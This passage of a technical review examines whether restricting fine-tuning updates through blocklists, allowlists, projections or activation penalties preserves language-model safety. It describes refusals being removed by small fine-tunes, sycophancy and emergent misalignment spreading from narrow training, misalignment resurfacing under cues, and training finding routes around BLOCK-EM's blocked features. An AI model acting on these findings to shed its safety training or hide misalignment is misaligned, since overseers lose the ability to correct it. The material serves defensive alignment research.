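The updates from harmful training and alignment training never had the largest overlap of any pair, in any layer of any model, although every pair overlapped more than chance. If safety had its own subspace, these two should have overlapped most, because they change safety in opposite ways. In the main comparison, the harmful update overlapped most with the math update. In the models trained only on safe answers, the safety update overlapped much more with the math update than with the harmful one.

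This is good evidence that the updates share output patterns, but it does not show that they are inseparable. Consider two updates to a tiny weight matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The two updates use the same two output patterns, so their overlap is 1. They are still perpendicular in weight space, because no entry is nonzero in both. A blocklist containing the second update would remove that update entirely and leave the first unchanged. The overlap does not reflect this difference because it is unaffected by which inputs trigger each output pattern.

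The team also compared the models' internal activity on 5,000 math prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The activity on the two harmful sets was sometimes no more alike than the activity on harmful and math prompts.

### What the study leaves open

Two blocklist methods reportedly restored most refusals with little loss of task performance. GuardSpace protects the model's response to harmful prompts, and SPF removes conflicts with a safety gradient. The Ponkshe experiments tested neither design. All their projections used subspaces from weight differences rather than safety gradients or the null space of harmful prompts. The projections also acted on output patterns, while GuardSpace restricts the inputs to which an update can respond.

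WSR-Tune's measurements suggest that safety inputs and math inputs are partly separate. This comparison of prompts comes closest to testing GuardSpace, which would hurt math capability if math and harmful prompts produced the same layer inputs. But the experiment involved no projected updates, and even when the strongest input patterns overlap, enough weaker ones can remain for learning.

Ponkshe and colleagues projected the updates after training, while GuardSpace and SPF constrain them during training. The losses in the table are therefore probably larger than the same constraint would cause if applied during training.

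Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a particular model may have directions that strongly control refusal, but they dispute that such directions form a stable subspace that affects only safety.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, reach a more optimistic conclusion on a different problem, adding safety to a model without damaging its abilities. They trained models on about 4,000 attempts to bypass safeguards, paired with safe replies. On Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA reduced the success rate of one set of attacks from 40.1% to 7.8%, while the score on MATH-500, a test of harder math problems, fell only from 71.2% to 70.2%. Full fine-tuning almost eliminated successful attacks but lowered the math score to 60.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning lowered MMLU from 54.5% to 9.3%, partly because the model began refusing harmless requests, whereas LoRA left it at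 53.5%. LoRA lowered MMLU more on Mistral-7B, from 56.8% to 53.4%.

Their explanation is that LoRA makes the safety update in directions nearly perpendicular to those the model already uses. They compared the eight strongest input directions of the safety update with those of the original weights. The largest cosine similarity between the two sets was typically below 0.1 with LoRA and above 0.4 with full fine-tuning.

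A value below 0.1 is close to chance, because random directions in a layer with 4,096 inputs often give a largest cosine of about 0.04 for a single matrix. Eight directions are also a small part of what such a layer does. The comparison with other subjects is more informative. LoRA training on finance or code produced higher similarities and damaged general ability more, so safety training may be unusually easy to add without such damage. This does not show that a projection can remove the harmful part of a later update, which may change the same weights in both useful and harmful ways.

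### How few directions a task needs

An allowlist permits a tiny share of all directions, so its cost depends on how many a task really needs. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured this for older language models. They restricted fine-tuning to a random subspace:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Mz$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original $D$ weights, $M$ is a fixed random matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, and training changes only the $d$ numbers in $z$. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ at which the model reaches a chosen standard, here 90% of the score from training every weight. For example, if full fine-tuning scores 85%, the restricted model must score at least 76.5%.

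RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, needed 322 random directions to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Letting training also adjust a scale for each layer reduced this to 207 numbers, but the permitted updates then no longer form a fixed subspace. A similar task with pairs of questions needed 774. Larger models and models with more pretraining generally needed fewer directions, and harder tasks needed more.

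The 90% standard is lenient because it counts accuracy that a model could get by guessing. On a yes-or-no task with equally common answers, a model that scores 81% instead of 90% meets the standard but has lost 9 of the 40 points it could gain over guessing, or 22.5%. Still, random subspaces with a few hundred dimensions can support a lot of learning, so an allowlist that forbids nearly every update doesn't necessarily reduce capability much.

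Random directions work because a large model has many solutions to the same task. Suppose that a small update $\Delta$ solves a task if it meets $s$ linear conditions, $C\Delta = c$. An allowlist with basis $U$ permits only $\Delta = Uz$, so the conditions become

$$CUz = c$$

If $U$ has at least $s$ random columns, these equations almost always have a solution. For example, in three dimensions, one condition defines a plane of solutions, and almost every line through the starting point meets that plane. Real models are not linear, but the linear case shows why the number of conditions can matter more than the number of weights.

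### Directions with the most energy can be the wrong ones

An alternative to random directions is to use the steep directions that contain most of the gradient. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* found one such direction for each class in the data, and the subspace they span changed slowly during training. *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?* (Song, Ahn and Yun, 2025) tested whether those directions are enough for learning with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches.

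Song, Ahn and Yun trained three small networks, including a transformer (the architecture of current language models), until the steep subspace contained over 95% of the gradient's length. They then projected every later update onto that subspace, recomputing it at each step. The training loss stopped falling, as it did in *BSFA*. When they instead removed the part of each update that lay in the steep subspace and kept the small remainder, training worked as well as before. The networks still had much to learn when the projection began, with the transformer's training accuracy at about 69%.

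Batch noise explains most of the gradient's concentration in the steep directions. Each batch pushes the weights slightly up one side or the other of a narrow valley, where the steep walls produce large gradients that later batches reverse. At a small learning rate, the gradient computed from all the data at once no longer pointed mainly in the steep directions. A later paper, *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations*, builds on this result and argues that movement in the steep subspace helps explain how sharply the loss curves, but not how training reduces the loss.

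A blocklist of the steep directions might therefore barely reduce capability. The matching allowlist failed, which is consistent with the intrinsic dimension results because a random subspace lies almost entirely outside a few steep directions. However, the networks were much smaller than current language models, and none of these experiments measured safety.

### Learning with thirteen numbers

Modern models can learn some tasks with far fewer directions than RoBERTa needed. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which updates each weight matrix $W$ with a weighted sum of fixed patterns $F_i$:

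$$\Delta W = v_1 F_1 + v_2 F_2 + \dots + v_u F_u, \qquad F_i = U\Sigma P_i V^\top$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the strongest singular components of $W$, and each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which many matrices can share, so the permitted updates form an exact subspace with one dimension per trained number. This makes TinyLoRA mathematically a hard allowlist, though nobody has tested its directions for safety.

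Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 76% to 91% on GSM8K with 13 trained numbers, and to 95% with 120. These results came from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem several times and receives a reward for each correct answer. Training on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that worked solutions make the model use capacity to learn wording that doesn't affect the answer. A right-or-wrong reward contains at most one bit of information per attempt, and all of it is about whether the answer was correct.

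Some of the gain on GSM8K may reflect learning how to present answers. In a second set-up, the same model scored 88.2% before training and 91.8% after training 13 numbers. The gains on harder tests are more convincing. Across six math benchmarks, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% with full fine-tuning. The smallest allowlist preserved about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and the allowlist of 196 numbers preserved 87%.

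Such small updates may not work for every model or task. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, and very small updates hardly helped small models. All the tests were in math, and Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. A task that requires new facts would probably need more directions. Most of the safety-preserving methods above train on example answers, and small subspaces performed much worse with that kind of training.

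### Why a small subspace can hold a harmful solution

The explanation for TinyLoRA's success also applies to harmful behaviour. A chat model has already learned from pretraining how to answer many of the requests it refuses, so removing its refusals may require little new knowledge. Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples for their attacks, and Wang and colleagues lowered a model's safety by moving its weights along a single direction. If refusals can be removed using fewer directions than a useful task needs, a random allowlist large enough for the task will usually be large enough to remove them too.

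To be selective, an allowlist has to exclude harm by its choice of directions. In the linear model, let $C_h$ contain the harmful conditions and $C_u$ the useful ones. The allowlist needs

$$C_h U = 0$$

while $C_u U z = c$ still has a solution. The first equation means that no permitted update changes the harmful behaviour. Both requirements can hold if the useful conditions are linearly independent of the harmful ones, but the cost rises as the two become more alike. Suppose that the harmful behaviour depends only on the first of two weights, and the useful task on the first plus one-tenth of the second. The only safe direction is then the second weight, which has to move by 10 to improve the task by 1. Without the constraint, a movement of about 1 would be enough. Such a long movement could disturb other behaviour even though it satisfies the constraint exactly.

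Experiments with LoRA's rank show that limiting the number of directions a weight update can use is not a dependable safeguard. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) studied emergent misalignment after fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on insecure code. As the rank rose from 1 to 64, broad misalignment fell close to zero. Part of the fall could have come from the model answering more questions with code, but misalignment also fell from 15.8% to 3.1% among its coherent prose replies. This may be because a general change of character needs fewer directions than the narrow habit of writing insecure code, so a tight limit on rank favours the general change. The 14-billion-weight version did not show this pattern.

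*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found the opposite in a model that processes both images and text. Misalignment increased with LoRA rank, though only slightly between 128 and 256. Neither experiment tests a fixed allowlist, because LoRA lets training choose its directions. But they do show that lowering the rank can reduce or increase misalignment, depending on the model and the training data.

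## Failures that nobody anticipated

Emergent misalignment is a useful test of coverage because hardly anyone expected it. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict it. Before it was discovered, no developer could have put the update directions that cause it on a blocklist. An allowlist might have stopped it, because an allowlist blocks unexamined directions by default. This is the main argument for allowlists, and it holds only if the trusted subspace contains no harmful updates.

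### Harmless changes that do harm together

An allowlist permits every combination of its directions, so testing each direction separately isn't enough. Let $z$ list how far an update moves along each trusted direction, and let $h(z)$ be the resulting harm. The allowlist is safe only if $h(z)$ stays acceptably low for every $z$ that training could reach. Because neural networks multiply weights together, harm doesn't have to add up across directions, so directions that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination.

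Suppose that a network has an unused connection, which multiplies a signal by one weight, $a$, and then by another, $b$. Both weights start at zero, and the signal does harm if it gets through. Then

$$h(a, b) = ab$$

Moving either $a$ or $b$, even to 100, does no harm while the other is zero. Moving both to 1 gives a harm of 1, and moving both to 2 gives a harm of 4. A developer who tested each axis separately would put both on the allowlist, and training could then produce the harm without breaking any rule. A blocklist based on the same tests would also fail, because it would contain neither axis.

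Testing pairs of directions would catch this example. For small movements, the harm is approximately

$$h(z) \approx \sum_i g_i z_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} z_i z_j$$

where $g_i$ is the slope along direction $i$ and $K_{ij}$ measures how directions $i$ and $j$ interact. Single-direction tests reveal only $g_i$ and $K_{ii}$, which are all zero in the example, while the harm comes from $K_{12} = 1$. An allowlist of 20 directions has 190 pairs to test. A blocklist for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix permits nearly all of its 16.8 million directions, which form about 141 trillion pairs. A small allowlist is therefore much easier to check, though passing every pair test still doesn't prove it safe. Harm equal to $abc$, for example, appears only when three weights move together.

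Limiting the length of the update also helps. If $a^2 + b^2$ is at most $r^2$, the harm $ab$ is at most $r^2/2$, so an update of length 0.1 can do at most 0.005 of harm. But with this limit, the model may not be able to move far enough to learn its task.

### Why a fixed list can go out of date

Measurements on the original model can miss these interactions. The slope of $ab$ is $(b, a)$, which is zero at the start, so a method that ranks directions by such slopes would treat both axes as unimportant. *SafeAnchor* builds its first list this way, from the Fisher information. Once training moves $a$ to 1, the slope becomes $(0, 1)$, and a new measurement would identify $b$ as dangerous. Updating the list can therefore catch some harmful combinations, but only if the developer has examples that reveal the harm, and there may be none for a failure that nobody anticipated.

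Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, show another way in which an initial measurement can mislead. Suppose that the fine-tuning gradient $g$ starts out perpendicular to the directions that matter to safety. After a short training time $t$, the weights have moved by approximately

$$-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2} K_{\text{task}}\, g$$

where $K_{\text{task}}$ contains the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. The first term is harmless, but the second can point into the safety directions, because the gradient turns as the weights move. Movement into those directions then grows with $t^2$. Since the damage grows with the square of that movement, it grows with $t^4$, so doubling the training time multiplies the early damage by 16.

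Springer and colleagues conclude that null-space projections and similar defences address only the initial state of a changing problem. Their proof doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it covers ordinary training without projection. If a method projects every step away from a fixed set of safety directions, it also removes the second term's movement along them. The objection does apply if the safety directions change during training, as they do in the $ab$ example.

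The experiments tested a warning score rather than a defence. The score measures how much a finished update overlaps with the directions that most affect safe answers. It separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones with full fine-tuning, but did not clearly separate them with LoRA.

Rules that act only when gradients conflict can also miss damage that has another cause. A few outlying examples whose gradients oppose safety are enough to make benign fine-tuning destroy refusals, but *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that this can happen without them too.

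### A direct comparison

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization* (2025), tested both kinds of constraint on failures that spread beyond the training domain. Their blocklist was gradient projection, which removes from each task gradient the part that lies along gradients from examples of good behaviour. Their allowlist was Safe LoRA. They also tried O-LoRA, with one adapter for the good examples and a perpendicular one for the task, and several methods that do not restrict weight directions:

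- mixing the good examples into the training data, with or without extra weight;
- a KL penalty, which discourages the model from changing its output probabilities on those examples;
- a penalty on changes in the model's internal activations on those examples;
- direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

The good examples made up less than a quarter of the training data and, as would be usual in practice, did not cover every context in which the failure appeared.

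In the first setting, the team trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to keep it from becoming misaligned on other subjects. To do this, they used about 300 general examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Simply mixing these examples into the training data slightly reduced alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned the medical task less well. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best tradeoffs. Safe LoRA did worse than most other methods, and O-LoRA did so badly that the team left it off the plots.

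Mixing good example answers into the training data can make a model less aligned. The team later explained that the answers came from a dataset of preferences, so some were good only in comparison with a worse answer, and that the model had not written them. Mixing them in taught the model to imitate those answers, whereas the KL penalty used the same prompts to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour.

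The second setting involved sycophancy, or agreement with a user's false claim. The team trained a Gemma model with 2 billion weights to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user asked the model to confirm a proposed answer, which was always correct. The model got better at mathematics, but it also began to confirm wrong answers that it could have corrected. This tendency spread to other mathematics and, more weakly, to questions about capital cities and medicine. To protect against it, the methods used examples in which an assistant corrected false claims about capital cities.

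Gradient projection had the best combination of mathematical ability and honesty in this setting. However, the confidence intervals were wide even with six training runs, so its lead over the KL and activation penalties is uncertain. Safe LoRA again performed poorly, and the team left it off the plot.

These results favour the blocklist, but gradient projection had an advantage because its examples showed an assistant refusing to agree with false claims. Somebody had already identified the kind of failure, though not every subject where it would appear. Safe LoRA was given no information about sycophancy, so its failure is closer to a test of whether an allowlist stops problems that nobody listed.

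Azarbal and colleagues suggest that Safe LoRA failed because it takes its trusted directions from the alignment difference, which may represent refusals well but not honesty. Chat training may also increase sycophancy, in which case the "safe" directions would include some that make the problem worse. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Safe LoRA's usual formula also rescales updates instead of projecting them, so its poor results may be weak evidence against an allowlist that works as intended.

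### Protection fades with distance

How well the good examples worked depended on their subject. In the sycophancy setting, only examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that subject, not corrections about capital cities or other distant subjects. The team calls the general link between semantic distance and success partly anecdotal, so they also built a simpler test.

Researchers taught a Gemma model to assign one of three colours to a point, based on its position and an accompanying word. The words came from seven categories, such as animals, foods and positive emotions. The model reached 100% accuracy, including on new words. They then reversed the colours for positive emotions only, and accuracy on every other category fell to zero.

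Adding examples with one word from another category taught the model the right colours for that word but usually not for others in its category. With random strings of characters, however, adding a single string recovered much of the accuracy on new strings. Adding five words from one category often improved accuracy on other categories too. Negative emotions were the hardest to protect, probably because they are so similar to the category being changed.

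This test used mixed data rather than projection, so it doesn't directly show how a blocklist would behave. But it suggests that failures closely related to the new task may be the hardest to prevent, and that a few examples from one subject do little to protect another.

### Blocking concepts instead of weight changes

A developer can also look inside the model for signs of an unexpected failure. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAFT, a method that blocks concepts in the model's activations. CAFT needs neither examples of the bad behaviour nor the questions that would reveal it.

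The method first fine-tunes the model normally and compares its activations before and after. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which the activations changed most, or a sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into separate features. Researchers read the texts that activate each direction most strongly and choose the directions that seem undesirable. In the emergent misalignment tests, some of the chosen directions were most active on text about violence, illegal activities or secrets.

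The team then trains the original model again on the same data, replacing each activation $y$ at the chosen layers with

$$y \mapsto (I - UU^\top)y$$

where $U$ contains the unwanted directions. The projection also removes those directions from the gradients that flow back through the layer, so training gets no signal to use them there. After training, the model runs without the projection. Like the block on the reversion direction, this is a blocklist on activations rather than on weight changes.

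In fine-tuning on insecure code, CAFT with principal components reduced the rate of misaligned answers 18-fold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6-fold on Mistral-Small-24B, though both models still learned to write insecure code. Stopping ordinary training earlier left much more misalignment for the same amount of insecure code. Blocking random directions, or the strongest ones, also worked less well than blocking those that researchers had chosen.

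The team also tested CAFT on misleading patterns present in all the training data. In one task, the model had to choose a grammatically correct pronoun, but the right answer always matched a gender stereotype about the person's profession. In another, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions on different subjects, and the model had to learn which one to ignore. The tests reversed these patterns. In some cases, CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100%. It failed when the two questions were about subject-verb agreement and pronouns, because the team could not separate the features for these closely related grammatical ideas.

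CAFT depends on people finding the right directions and interpreting them correctly, which takes a lot of manual work. The team says that examples of good behaviour, when available, would probably work better against emergent misalignment. They also warn that the model might still use a blocked concept if the projection doesn't fully remove it, or might learn a different bad behaviour that nobody blocked. CAFT can catch a failure that nobody has seen in the model's answers, but only if somebody recognises the concept behind it.

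### Whether the activations or the gradients matter

CAFT changes both activations and gradients. Casademunt later tested the two changes separately on the same models. In one model, removing the concept from the activations while letting gradients through worked nearly as well as CAFT, and blocking only the gradients failed. In the other, blocking only the gradients gave most of CAFT's benefit, and changing only the activations had no effect. She does not know why the models differ, but suggests that one may have had other misaligned directions that were easy to learn.

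*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that projecting a misaligned persona out of the activations throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, but applying the same projection to the weight gradients made no difference. Projecting a random subspace of the same size out of the activations left broad misalignment at 27.5%.

This result shows that knowing the right concept may not be enough for a weight blocklist to work. The persona already exists in the original model, so later layers might learn to respond to it more strongly even if the constrained weights cannot write more of it into the activations. The blocklist would have to cover those changes as well.

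### Side effects on other behaviour

Intervening on one unwanted trait can also change behaviour that nobody targeted. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) studied a method that adds an unwanted trait to the activations during training. This weakens the training pressure to build the trait into the weights, and the developer removes the addition afterwards. CAFT intervenes in the opposite way, but both methods aim to keep the model from learning the trait.

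The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on data that encourages it to invent facts, or hallucinate. The strongest steering against hallucination lowered the hallucination score only to 77.3%, but the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. The fine-tuning data had weakened the model's refusals, so the steering may have mainly reversed that damage.

Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. It raised the success rate of harmful requests from 8.2% to 11.9% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate on that benchmark was the same after training as before, but compliance with a different set of unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. General knowledge scores and the coherence of replies hardly changed, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. Each result comes from one training run, but the larger changes are unlikely to be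 noise.

Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same rate of broadly misaligned answers could differ greatly across eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. A constraint could therefore lower the overall rate while making one of these behaviours worse.

### Methods that list no weight directions

Kaczér and colleagues compared Safe LoRA with methods that need no list of directions. One was a KL penalty, which they applied to the training data itself. Another, LDIFS, penalises changes in the model's internal activations. Interleaving adds ordinary requests with good answers throughout the training data, and in this study the added examples equalled 5% of the original ones.

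The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on four sets of bad answers. Each cell gives the rate of misaligned answers to general questions, with the rate in the training subject in brackets. An ideal method would lower the first number without changing the second, because the model is supposed to learn to give bad answers in the training subject.

| Method | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
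|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4.0% (51.6%) | 25.3% (22.7%) | 19.8% (51.7%) | 26.3% (16.8%) |
| Safe LoRA | 2.2% (33.7%) | 19.7% (9.6%) | 5.8% (33.1%) | 15.6% (5.6%) |
| LDIFS | 3.6% (53.0%) | 26.8% (22.0%) | 20.2% (51.3%) | 24.4% (17.7%) |
| KL penalty | 0.4% (25.7%) | 2.2% (8.7%) | 1.6% (35.8%) | 2.0% (6.6%) |
| Interleaving | 0.6% (51.7%) | 2.3% (21.2%) | 4.4% (52.0%) | 1.4% (17.2%) |

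On average, the KL penalty removed 91.5% of the general misalignment, interleaving removed 87.1%, and Safe LoRA removed about 45%. Safe LoRA also prevented much of the narrow learning, so it was worse than interleaving on both measures. But interleaving sometimes made replies less coherent. On the security data, the share of incoherent answers to general questions rose from 19.4% to 26.1%.

The KL penalty is like an allowlist in that it discourages every change in the outputs, including changes that nobody has examined. That may be why it reduced misalignment so well. It may also explain why it did so badly on an arithmetic task in which the plus and multiplication signs swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30.0% accuracy, Safe LoRA 28.6% and interleaving 29.4%, but accuracy with the KL penalty was zero. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, which also required substantial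 learning, so the harm seems to depend on whether the task contradicts what the model originally does.

Azarbal and colleagues applied their KL penalty only to examples of good behaviour. This leaves the model freer to change on the task, but the protection from the penalty depends more on what those examples cover.

The protection may also last only as long as the penalty. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an earlier post on the same research as the expert survey, reports that training with a KL penalty can produce a model that is misaligned only in the training subject. When training continued without the penalty, the model became broadly misaligned. The broadly misaligned solution fits the training data better and is more stable under small weight changes, so ordinary training tends to return to it.

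Another alternative is inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, such as one telling the model that it is malicious, and then leaves it out when people use the model. The idea is that the instruction already accounts for the bad answers, so training changes the model's general character less.

Kaczér and colleagues tested this on the larger Qwen2.5-32B. On the legal data, without protection, general misalignment was 40.8% and misalignment on legal questions was 31.3%. The KL penalty reduced these to 5.8% and 7.7%, inoculation to 4.5% and 14.9%, and interleaving to 3.2% and 28.4%, so interleaving interfered least with the task. Steering with an "evil" persona lowered general misalignment to 0.6%, but it also almost eliminated the narrow behaviour, which fell to 0.9%. Each score comes from a single run.

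Some methods also impaired learning when a smaller model was trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. Training alone raised the model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. Accuracy reached 91.0% with inoculation and 91.3% with 5% interleaved data. It fell to 87.7% with a weak KL penalty and to 61.3% with a strong one, which was lower than before training. With the strongest persona steering, it was 38.3%.

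### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Standard test questions can make these methods look safer than they are. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* finds that much of the disagreement about interleaving comes from the length of the test prompts, because longer prompts substantially change the measured rate of misalignment.

Misalignment can also depend on the content of the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversation. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. But when they asked for answers as Python code, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. The ordinary conversation had mostly confined the misalignment to prompts that resembled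 the harmful examples.

Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. After the team trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the misalignment could return under harmless instructions, such as a request to be truthful, that had no such effect on the original model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when its activations are closer to those of the training instruction.

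Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's reduced the problem but did not remove it. In one test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, repeating the training instruction produced misaligned replies 11.6% of the time after training on the model's own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's.

Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, attribute the weakness of interleaving to a misleading pattern in the data. In a dataset of bad medical advice, every description of a medical situation comes with a bad answer, while the added safety examples never mention such situations. The model can therefore learn to behave badly whenever the situation appears, even if the request has nothing to do with medicine. To prevent this, they copy sentences that describe a situation from the training prompts and attach them to safety examples with good answers. This method requires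 no list of harmful subjects and no labels for the bad examples.

In the test on Qwen2.5-7B, one sentence about the training subject came before a general question. The table shows the share of coherent answers that were misaligned. All the versions with safety data added the same amount, 20% of the original set.

| Safety data added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
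| Ordinary examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half with everyday situations | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half with situations from the training data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The third row is especially relevant to unanticipated failures because its situations came from unrelated conversations. They still removed most of the misalignment that ordinary safety examples had left. Situations from the training data worked even better, and the model kept its narrow behaviour. On four harmless tasks, the method scored better than ordinary fine-tuning or within 1.3 points of it. But Mai and Kaczér warn that the method covers only cues in the training prompts, so a different trigger, such as an unusual output format, could still cause misalignment.

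Neither team tested gradient projection or Safe LoRA with such cues, so a weight constraint that performs well on the standard questions could have the same hidden weakness.

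## How training finds a way around a constraint

A constraint can also fail without any special prompt, because continued training can produce the unwanted behaviour through weight updates the constraint still allows. Attackers can look for such updates on purpose, but gradient descent lowers the loss along whatever directions remain available, so evasion also happens when everyone involved wants the constraint to work.

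Suppose that the training data rewards a harmful behaviour $h$, which depends on two weights:

$$h = a + 0.1b$$

Both weights start at zero, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(h - 1)^2$. Ordinary training produces 99% of the behaviour through $a$, because $a$ has the larger effect. A developer who examined the result might reasonably block $a$. Training would then move only $b$, which would have to reach 10, and the error would shrink about 100 times more slowly. The blocklist would appear to work in a short test, but a long enough run would produce the same behaviour.

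### Penalising twenty internal features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) give a detailed example of evasion in *BLOCK-EM*. They tried to prevent emergent misalignment by stopping a model from strengthening the internal features that cause it. Their method constrains activations, not weights, so it doesn't show how long a weight blocklist would remain effective.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of wrong financial advice, then compared this misaligned copy with the original using a sparse autoencoder that represents the activity at layer 20 of 32 with about 131,000 features. They ran both models on 44 prompts meant to elicit misbehaviour and kept the 250 features whose activation rose most after fine-tuning and the 250 whose activation fell most.

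Next they tested which of these 500 features affect behaviour. They pushed the original model's activations along each feature to see whether that model became misaligned, and pushed the misaligned model's activations the other way to see whether it recovered. For the best candidates, they varied how hard they pushed and recorded the largest effect that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They kept the top 20 features.

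The method then trains the original model again with an added penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \in K^+} [z_k - z_k^0]_+^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} [z_k^0 - z_k]_+^2\right]$$

Here $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ in the model being trained, and $z_k^0$ is its activation in the original model on the same text. $K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment and $K^-$ those that fall. The bracket replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the words of the training answers. The penalty is a soft blocklist that acts on each feature in only one direction. If a feature in $K^+$ has an activation of 2 in the original model, an activation of 3 adds 1 to the penalty and an activation of 1.5 adds nothing.

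After one pass through the financial data, a model with ordinary fine-tuning gave misaligned answers 40% of the time on a separate set of 29 prompts. The rate was 21% with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and 2.8% with $\lambda = 100{,}000$, but 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. Using the same 20 features also reduced misalignment from other kinds of bad training data, by an average of 93% across six domains with $\lambda = 13{,}000$. Incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models' success at giving the bad advice in their training data fell by about 4%.

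Choosing the features by causal tests mattered, since penalising 20 random features had no effect on misalignment and penalising the 20 whose activation had changed most reduced it only partly. BLOCK-EM also gave a better tradeoff between safety and task performance than a KL penalty, inoculation prompting or preventative steering.

### Misalignment returns with more training

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even when the penalty was heavily weighted. After two passes with $\lambda = 3{,}000$, the misalignment rate was about 32%. Yet the penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features were still suppressed.

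The researchers considered three explanations. The features might have changed their meaning during training, so the penalty no longer acted on the right thing. The list might have been incomplete, letting other features at layer 20 take over the role of the listed ones. Or the layers after layer 20, which the penalty does not reach, might have learned to produce misalignment without the usual signal.

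The autoencoder still reconstructed the activity at layer 20 well throughout the longer training, which makes a large drift in the features' meanings less likely. But good overall reconstruction doesn't prove that each of the 20 features kept its meaning.

They froze layers 21 to 32 and repeated the longer training. Misalignment still returned, so evasion does not require changes in those later layers. Freezing them did help in the shorter runs, where the penalty then reduced misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no extra incoherence.

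To locate the signal more directly, the researchers ran the misaligned model but, at each word it wrote, replaced its layer 20 activations with those of the original model. Misalignment fell to zero, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals, even though the later layers were still those of the misaligned model. The later layers therefore depended on a signal already present at layer 20. Because the researchers replaced all the activations at that layer, the experiment did not identify which features were responsible.

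Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search for features on the model in which misalignment had returned and found 20 promising ones. They scored each by how much misalignment it could add to the original model and remove from the misaligned one. The scores averaged 14%, compared with 24% for the original list. Training with a combined list of 100 features from the two searches kept misalignment lower throughout the longer runs.

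The best explanation for these results is that the first list was incomplete. But the combined list was also five times as long, and in shorter runs a list's length mattered more than the source of its features. Testing a list of 100 features from the first search alone would show whether the improvement came from finding the new route or from blocking more features. Evasion was also especially likely in this set-up because every training example rewarded harmful advice. Training on harmless task data may create much less pressure to restore a blocked behaviour.

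### Other routes through the weights

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a more direct test of weight constraints, in which blocking the persona subspace in the weight gradients had no effect and about 27% of answers remained misaligned. Another run kept only the part of each gradient inside the subspace, which makes it an allowlist of suspect directions. In that run, 11.5% of answers were still misaligned, although the model also learned its narrow task less well. Training could therefore produce some misalignment with updates only inside the subspace, and about the usual amount with updates only outside it.

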